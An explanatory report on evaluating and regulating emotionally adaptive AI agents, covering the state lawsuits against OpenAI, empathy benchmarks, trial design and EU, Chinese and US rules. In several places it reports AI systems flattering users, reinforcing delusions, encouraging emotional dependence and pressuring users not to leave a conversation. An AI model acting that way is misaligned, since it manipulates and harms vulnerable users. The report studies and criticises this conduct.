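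The states' central allegation is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states have yet to prove this. Experiments on warmth and sycophancy make parts of the argument plausible in general, but they can't establish what OpenAI intended or what caused harm to a particular person.

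OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

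Those figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but the lawsuits are mainly about teenagers who aren't typical. The same teenager can also use ChatGPT for both homework and company. If 95 teenagers out of 100 spend five minutes a day on it and the other five spend three hours, the average is still under 14 minutes. Phang and colleagues found that emotional use was similarly concentrated among a small number of people, so evidence about how the heaviest users are doing would be more useful.

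## How should these systems be evaluated?

OpenAI's reliance tests score what a model writes, so a model could score very well while its users grew just as dependent on it. Other tests of affective agents have a similar gap. Researchers can test an agent at five levels, and an agent that passes at one level can fail at the next. The table shows how this could happen on the support line.

| Level | Typical test | How an agent could pass here and fail at the next level |
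|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Compare the agent's estimate with the caller's own report | It correctly labels the caller "frustrated", then asks for the account number a fourth time |
| Quality of the reply | Judges rate transcripts | It writes an apology that judges admire, but the caller has already heard two and feels fobbed off |
| The user's experience | The caller answers a questionnaire | The caller feels understood, but the refund never arrives |
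| The user's outcomes | Check whether the money arrived | The refund arrives, so the caller stops checking what the agent says, including its mistakes |
| Harm over time | Follow users for months, alongside a comparison group | A study that finds no harm may still have been too small or too short |

Recognition tests measure how well an agent identifies a user's emotions, but not how well it adapts to them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that models that were excellent at perceiving emotion often failed to stay empathetic during an interaction. Raters can catch rude or dangerous replies before any user sees them, but only users can say whether they felt understood, and they may say so just as readily after a false promise. Outcome records can show whether a user received a refund, for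 example, but a comparison group is needed to tell whether the agent made the difference, because some refunds would have come anyway.

Harm that develops over time is the hardest to test for. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) separates how people rely on an AI from what happens to them as a result, and points out that a single supportive reply may be appropriate in itself. A test of single replies can't detect harm that builds up over hundreds of them. Serious harm may also be rare, so a study can miss it. If researchers follow 400 users and none comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of people). By comparison, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking in a given week.

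### Asking the user

Researchers often measure perceived empathy with the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS), published in 2024. After using a system, people rate ten statements, shown in random order, on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six statements cover emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state." The other four cover understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my goals."

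PETS measures what users perceive, so an agent can score higher on the statement "The system expressed emotions" just by acting more emotional. Similarly, agreeing with "I trusted the system" doesn't show whether the system deserved that trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw emotionally supportive text presented as the chatbot's "thinking" rated its emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 35 among people who saw no such text. A developer could therefore raise the score by changing what appears on the screen.

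Empathy ratings may not be comparable across languages. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a Chinese version of the scale with 400 people, some answering in Chinese and some in English. Both groups rated an empathic system similarly, but those answering in Chinese rated a non-empathic one substantially higher. A company that replaced a plain agent with an empathic one would probably measure a smaller improvement in Chinese than in English, even if the new agent behaved identically in both languages.

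### Asking somebody else

Outside judges can rate thousands of conversations without bothering users. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts, online workers and several language models to rate the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

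The median agreement between experts was 0.58. They agreed most about visible behaviour, such as how much practical advice a reply contained (0.77). They agreed much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings (0.29), which is closer to what an affective agent is supposed to do.

None of these judges was the person asking for help. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had the users do the judging. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots and labelled their own feelings along the way. At each turn, they judged what the chatbot had done, said what they would have wanted, wrote their own ideal reply, and ranked it against two by the chatbot.

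In a pilot, three outsiders read seven of these conversations and predicted which of two replies the participant had preferred. One was right 72% of the time, but another was right only 50%, no better than chance. Although the pilot was tiny, it is a reason not to treat an outsider's approval as a substitute for the user's.

Models did no better on average. Of the 11 tested, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting preferred replies, with 65%, but the worst at predicting which behaviours participants had wanted. Mistral Large was the best at predicting wanted behaviours but the worst on one measure of emotion recognition. A single "emotional intelligence" score would hide these differences, and *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon et al., 2026) likewise recommends giving voice systems separate scores.

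### Benchmarks

The older benchmarks resemble exams. EmoBench has 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese about what people in short scenarios feel, why they feel it and how best to respond. According to *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025), EmoBench doesn't explicitly score whether a response would help or harm anyone. Models have also become very good at such exams. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests designed for people, who averaged 56%. The six included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

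EQ-Bench gives models difficult role-plays. In the benchmark's third version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares two models' responses on eight criteria, including insight and whether the model validates or challenges the user appropriately. These comparisons are used to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings only compare models with each other, so the top-ranked model may still perform poorly.

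*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to people who seek companionship, using 368 prompts derived from Reddit users' accounts of emotional experiences with ChatGPT. In one prompt, the user says the model is the only one who truly understands them. Another model rates how far each reply encourages the bond or sets a boundary. All four models tested encouraged the bond more than they set boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude 4 did.

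INTIMA treats follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a retention tactic. One of the rating schemes Kumar and colleagues used credits questions that encourage a person to say more. OpenAI's sample reply, which asks what makes talking to the chatbot easier than talking to people, could therefore gain marks under that scheme but lose them under INTIMA. A developer has to decide which scheme suits the product before looking at the scores.

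Newer benchmarks simulate whole conversations. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 agents, each in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users. These users reveal more about themselves only if the agent earns their trust. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that the couple will be very happy. She stops confiding because she finds it unbearable when people tell her not to worry.

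Liu and colleagues describe the most common failure as substituting warmth for substance. Three models ranked near the bottom despite being optimised for role-play. The main ranking leaves out penalties for harmful behaviour. Subtracting them lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's basic capability score from 0.78 to 0.55, so anyone choosing a companion from the ranking should look at both scores.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 26 benchmarks into 809 measures. These cover much more than emotion, including whether a model encourages human relationships or makes a user's decisions for them. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, talked to simulated teenagers and adults for up to six turns. On mental and emotional health, models showed the desired behaviour in 79% of tests but avoided the harmful behaviour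 in only about 53%. They also encouraged dependence more often with teenagers than with adults.

| Benchmark | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| AttuneBench | Claude Opus 4.6: 54.3; Grok 4: 50.1 | Highest and lowest of 11 models, out of 100, for predicting users' feelings and judgements |
| CompanionBench, in English | GPT-5.5: 8.27; Claude Opus 4.8: 8.24; lowest role-play model: 4.28 | Ratings on ten relationship skills, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
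| ImpactBench, desired behaviour | 68.7% | Share of tests in which models did something beneficial |
| ImpactBench, harmful behaviour | 53.1% | Share of tests in which models avoided a specified harm |

The simulated users in ImpactBench were designed to make models fail, so its figures do not mean that models behave harmfully in almost half of ordinary conversations. CompanionBench has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether 8.27 is better or worse than a good friend would score.

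### Can a model judge another model?

Most of these scores depend on a language model as the judge. Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. The median agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about the same as the agreement among the experts, and the model was more reliable than the online workers. In ImpactBench, a majority of the experts reviewing each case agreed with the judge's verdict 83% of the time.

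The ImpactBench judge was also inconsistent. When it assessed the same 240 conversations three times, all three verdicts matched for only 82.5% of them. Random errors like these largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent bias doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that judges favoured models from their own company by 0.21 points in English, while only 0.06 points separated the top three models. They used judges from three companies and corrected for how strict each one was. ImpactBench used a single judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models under test.

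A panel of judges helps only if researchers report its disagreements in enough detail. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three judges for INTIMA, each rating a behaviour's relevance as low, medium or high, and all three gave different answers in about 1.57% of cases. That figure leaves out every case in which two judges outvoted the third, so the judges may have agreed less often than it suggests.

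*MICA* (2026) describes EMPA, a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the distressed user and also judges whether the other model has comforted that user. Any error in how Gemini represents distress will affect both the role-play and the scoring. *AEQ-Bench* (2026) found that models judging voice agents matched human judgements of overall quality but were unreliable on the finer points of vocal expression, so evaluating tone of voice still requires human listeners.

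### A trial that isolates adaptation

None of these benchmarks can show whether adapting to emotion helps anybody. For that, a company needs a trial with the sham-adaptation control that the early experiments lacked. It would randomly assign callers to one of three agents:

- a plain agent, which answers the question and never responds to emotion
- a sham agent, which gives the emotional responses from another caller's session
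- a real agent, which responds to the caller's own estimated emotion

If the real agent apologised to one caller at the second and sixth turns, a caller in the sham group gets apologies at the same turns, regardless of how that caller feels. Comparing the sham and plain groups measures the effect of emotional behaviour, and comparing the real and sham groups measures the added effect of timing it to the caller's mood.

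The model could spoil this comparison by detecting anger in the words of a caller in the sham group and responding to it. To prevent this, the company could have the model write a plain answer in all three groups and let separate software add the emotional sentence. The company should also pair callers who have the same kind of problem, so that an apology for a double payment doesn't appear in a call about a lost password. Such callers will often get annoyed at the same moments, which makes the sham agent harder to outperform. This is still a fair test, because a simple rule based on the call log could find those moments without analysing anyone's voice.

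The real agent should beat both the sham agent and the plain one. If it beats only the sham agent, badly timed apologies may simply be annoying, and the company would do as well with no apologies at all. The talking-car experiment left the same doubt.

The number of callers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Researchers express it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

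*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*²

Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation requires *n* = 16/0.2² = 400 callers per group, so three groups would need 1,200. If about half of callers normally get their problem solved, this is enough to detect a rise to 60%.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the earlier example, callers' satisfaction was 3.9 with the sham agent and 4.0 with the real one. If the standard deviation is 1 point, *d* is 0.1 and each group needs 1,600 callers. Inaccurate emotion recognition also shrinks the effect, and so increases the number needed, because an agent that often misreads its callers becomes more like the sham agent. A busy support line could still recruit 4,800 people fairly quickly. Most experiments on affective agents before language models had fewer than 100 participants.

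The company should decide in advance that the main comparison is between the real and sham agents, and that the main outcome is whether the caller's problem was solved. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and advertise only the one that improved.

### Tests to run before release

A trial takes time and exposes real users to the agent. Developers can run some cheaper tests first:

- Ask the same factual questions with and without a stated emotion, and with and without a false belief. Standard tests can miss the accuracy that a model loses when it becomes warmer. The developer should also try adding an unemotional sentence of similar length, since any extra text may change an answer. If 60 answers out of 1,000 change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the score falls by only 4 points, but the emotion has affected 80 answers.
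- Try to leave. Simulated users should say goodbye early and late in conversations, sounding cheerful in some and lonely in others, and repeat it if the agent keeps talking. Testers then count the replies that apply pressure. Even a clean result has limits: the wellbeing app Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.
- Measure false alarms with a realistic mix of messages. The example detector whose alarms were right only one time in eight would be right 99% of the time if half the people in the test were distressed.
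- Compare results between groups, including age groups, languages, accents and people with mental health conditions. In AttuneBench, all 11 models were worse at tracking the feelings of participants who had a mental health diagnosis, with an average score of 0.20 compared with 0.31 for the others. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the gap may partly reflect those five people. Finding a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 people from each.

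The developer should repeat these tests whenever the underlying model changes, and should include long conversations. In AttuneBench, most models became less accurate at judging a chatbot's behaviour as conversations went on.

### Why not just measure satisfaction?

Satisfaction ratings and session lengths are convenient measures of success because companies already collect them. Satisfaction matters, since an agent that everyone dislikes is unlikely to help many people, but users can also be satisfied with an agent that flatters them or misreads their feelings. Participants in the French trial rated their AI conversations as pleasant while becoming lonelier than the control group.

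Ratings also leave out people who give up. Suppose 60 callers out of 100 stay to the end and rate the agent 4.5 out of 5, while 40 hang up and would have rated it 2. The company sees an average of 4.5, but the average for all 100 callers would be 3.5. If the agent becomes worse and drives away more of its unhappiest callers, the average the company sees may rise.

Session length is harder to interpret because it can change for good or bad reasons. A two-minute support call may mean that the agent found a duplicate payment right away, or that the caller gave up. An hour with a companion app may be a good conversation, or the user may have spent 40 minutes of it trying to leave. Session length is useful only alongside other evidence, such as whether the caller received a refund for the duplicate payment. If someone's use of a companion app jumps from 20 minutes a day to three hours, that is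 a good reason to find out how they are doing rather than treat the increase as a success.

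## What do laws and standards require?

In China, the provider of a companion app must step in when it finds signs that a user depends on the app too much. The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent rule. Its provisions on emotion mainly restrict how and where a system may detect a person's emotions. California and New York regulate companion chatbots directly but require much less of providers than China does.

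### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data are measurements of someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) points out that the term is broader in the Act than in the EU's data protection law, because the data need not be enough to identify anyone.

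The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system that infers emotions from keystrokes as an emotion recognition system, but not one that infers them from typed text, because the content of a typed message is not biometric data. The emotion rules therefore cover a phone agent that infers a customer's frustration from the pitch of their voice, but not a chat agent that infers it from the typed words "this is the third time I've told you". The same reasoning suggests that the rules don't cover an agent that transcribes a call and analyses only the words, but this is less certain because the Commission's example concerns typing.

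The draft also distinguishes detecting a raised voice from inferring anger. Software that infers a feeling from a smile or a shout counts as emotion recognition, even if its maker calls the result an "angry attitude", but software that counts how often a newsreader smiles does not. Physical states such as pain and tiredness aren't treated as emotions, so the definition excludes a car that detects drowsiness in its driver. It would cover a car that inferred a driver's sadness from their face and changed its voice to match.

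Language models fit this scheme badly, because they can respond to a caller's mood without labelling it. The definition depends on the system's purpose, which authorities judge largely from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to Mayer Brown, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, will be treated as intending those uses too. Google describes its "Affective Dialog" setting as responding to tone of voice and emotional expressions, so it would struggle to deny that this is the setting's purpose. OpenAI makes no such claim for GPT-Live, but a company could prompt the model to listen for anger in callers' voices, and some of the provider's obligations might then pass to that company.

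*Intentionality Unlocked*, a European Partnership for Democracy commentary, argues that this focus on intention makes it very difficult to classify any application that affects elections as high-risk. The rules on emotion recognition have a similar weakness, since a provider could offer a system that can recognise emotions while denying that this is its purpose.

### Banned at work and school, high-risk elsewhere

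The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that employers can't use webcams or voice recognition to track how their staff feel. If the agent on the support line transfers a caller to an employee and the software keeps analysing the call, it will pick up the employee's voice as well as the customer's. The company must then make sure that the software doesn't infer the employee's emotions.

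The ban also covers the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor, which monitored students' faces and body movements. A European school could not use this monitoring in ordinary lessons, but it could use a tutor that inferred confusion from typed answers.

The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, a legal category that does not mean a particular product has been found dangerous. The Commission's examples include a call-centre system that judges anger from tone, pitch and volume to decide when to bring in a human agent, which is almost exactly the support line case. They also include a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the results.

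A system that only does a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, unless it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their behaviour. Software that assesses callers' tempers to decide who should talk to them probably profiles them, so the support line is unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

The Commission justifies the classification partly by citing doubts about the science. But software often misreads emotions from words too, and the classification doesn't cover typed text. The legal distinction makes more sense as privacy protection, since callers choose their words but can't easily control a tremble in their voice. That argument is weaker for a companion app, where people may type things they would never tell another person.

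High-risk systems will need human oversight and a plan for monitoring them after release, among other things. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Systems already in service by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a support agent launched this year could avoid the duties for a long time. The duties could apply to it sooner if replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

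William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that industry got the detailed guidance it had asked for in the same week that the deadline moved by 16 months. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission aims to finalize the guidelines by the end of 2026. The final version will not bind the courts.

### Telling the caller

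Since 2 August 2026, a deployer, the organisation that uses an emotion recognition system, must tell everyone exposed to it that the system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must get this information clearly and no later than their first exposure. The duty covers children, and it also applies when a company analyses recordings of calls after they end. Deployers can choose the form of the notice, such as a pop-up before a game starts.

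On the support line, a recorded sentence would be enough: "This call uses software that estimates your mood from your voice." The provider must separately make sure callers know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, and this part of the Act doesn't require the company to say why it is estimating callers' moods or to let them refuse. Data protection law may require more. The notice could also change what the software measures, because some callers will sound angry on purpose if they learn that it gets them a human being.

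### The EU's ban on manipulation

A separate ban, in force since February 2025, applies whether or not a system reads emotions. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans harmfully exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. BusinessWorld gives the example of deceptive design features ("dark patterns") that manipulate users into large financial commitments. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

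The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The harm from offering a tired caller a $60 credit instead of a refund is probably too small to qualify. A sales bot that waits until a customer is sad exploits a real weakness, but the Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include a passing low mood. A companion app's plea to stay might delay a user by only a minute, so a regulator would have to show how hundreds of them had harmed someone over time. Ordinary consumer law may be easier to use in these cases.

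### China's rules on companions

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services for the public that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They apply whether a service senses emotion through text, voice or video.

The Measures exclude customer service and education, as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports, but only if these services do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The condition appears in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the Measures, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the exclusion the same way. A support agent that apologises for a duplicate payment is almost certainly exempt,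 but a tutor that comforts the same child every evening might not be.

Providers of anthropomorphic AI interaction services may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists both prohibitions.

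Another article prohibits providers from aiming to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that maximised conversation turns, as XiaoIce's developers did, could argue that long conversations are not the same as dependence. A regulator could answer that maximising turns rewards dependence as well as long conversations.

The rule on leaving is more specific. When a user asks to exit, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. If "I think I'll log off now" counts as such a request, then replying "I exist solely for you, remember?" clearly breaks the rule. So does the friendlier "one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longest in the experiment with Jessie.

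### A duty to notice

The Measures also require providers to notice how users are doing. They set out several responses:

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that an AI is producing the replies |
| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user how long they have been using the service |
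| Extreme emotional swings | Promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
| A clear threat to life or health, such as self-harm, or a major financial loss | Intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

When users register, providers must ask for the contact details needed for the last response. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

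If the provider has misjudged the user, calling the user's mother can do a good deal of harm, while a calming reply does little. Because the Measures require the danger to be clear, providers have a reason to use a stricter detector, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more people at risk. The Measures don't specify an acceptable error rate.

An earlier draft of the Measures required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final Measures dropped this requirement. The draft also required companies to get users' consent before training models on their conversations, but the final version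 requires consent only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had expected regulators to soften that rule because nearly all AI companies train on users' conversations.

### Criticism, and what companies did

Much of the criticism concerns what the rules cover. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the final Measures need better definitions and do not make clear which companies are responsible, since one firm may supply the model and another the app. They also argue that the Measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take users' mental state into account. That would protect a lonely 40-year-old as well as a teenager, but the provider would need to know even more about its users' mental states.

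Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed a test for "emotional interaction" before the rules were finalised. A conversation would qualify if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotion, the result affects its output, and it has a "structured empathetic style". The first two describe any affective agent, so the support line would qualify if it adapted to a caller's anger even once. The final rules avoid this by requiring the emotional interaction to continue over time, but they set no minimum duration.

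Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find the draft rules extremely difficult to put into practice. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that several large companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, shut down companion services to comply. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old user, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye.

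Rules against emotional dependence thus hurt people who were already dependent. The Measures require companies to announce a closure in advance if they can, but not to help attached users through it. Some users tried to recreate their partners by uploading old chats to other apps, which the Measures make easier by giving people the right to copy their chat histories. ByteDance also directed its users to another of its apps, built around AI characters. Some users have probably transferred their attachment elsewhere, and nobody yet knows whether those who lost companions now see more of their friends.

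The fines are small compared with the EU's. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider pays at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company than the fine.

### The same agents in both places

The two regimes are strict about different products, as the table shows.

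| System | EU's AI Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent that apologises after asking for the account number three times | No emotion recognition rules | Exempt |
| Support agent that infers anger from callers' voices | High-risk, and callers must be told | Exempt, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction |
| Companion app that uses only text | No emotion recognition rules | Fully covered |
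| Companion app that infers mood from voice or video | High-risk, and users must be told | Fully covered |
| School tutor that infers boredom from pupils' faces | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Exempt, unless it offers continuing emotional interaction |

In the EU, all five systems must also respect the bans on manipulation and exploitation, and users must know that they are dealing with an AI.

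European law adds to the case for the simplest design for the support line, an apology triggered by the call log, because this uses no biometric data. By giving up voice analysis, whose value is doubtful anyway, the company would avoid having to notify callers and, later, having to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

Companion apps face a harder choice. A company could satisfy both regimes by looking for distress only in what users write, but it could then miss someone who says "I'm fine" in a voice that suggests otherwise. European law makes it burdensome to analyse voices for distress, and its emotion rules do not penalise a provider for missing it. Chinese law gives providers a reason to examine everything a user reveals, which may help a person in danger but also means closer monitoring of everyone else.

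### California and New York

The two American laws apply to companion chatbots regardless of how the chatbots detect emotion. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Both exempt chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so they don't cover the support line. Singer and Sheehan note that it is less clear whether the laws cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use for company.

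California also requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Neither law has a ban like China's on inducing emotional dependence. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares them with the Chinese draft and describes the American approach as procedural. It lets adults decide how close they want to get to a chatbot, and intervenes mainly to prevent extreme harm such as suicide. Chinese regulators instead assume that users are vulnerable. Evidence that people can enjoy talking to an AI while becoming lonelier gives some support to this assumption, though not necessarily to every rule based on it.

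California lets people who have been harmed sue for damages, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Relying on lawsuits lets companies choose their own safeguards, but a user who sues must show that the company broke the law and that this caused an injury, which is difficult when the harm is a gradual withdrawal from friends. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on general consumer protection law, which applies whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion.

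### IEEE 7014

In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard that sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using "emulated empathy", meaning systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotional states. It therefore covers more than any of these laws. It applies to the support line and the companion app, whether they use text or voice, and even to a character that displays emotion without sensing anyone else's.

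The standard's weakness is that companies can ignore it. A careful developer may find it useful for planning a product, and a customer could require it in a contract, but following it does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act, which relies on separate European standards. In China, regulators have used technical standards to turn broad rules into specific tests. The committee that writes these standards has called for proposals for one to support the rules on AI companions. The new standard's definition of "emotional interaction" could determine which chatbots those rules cover.
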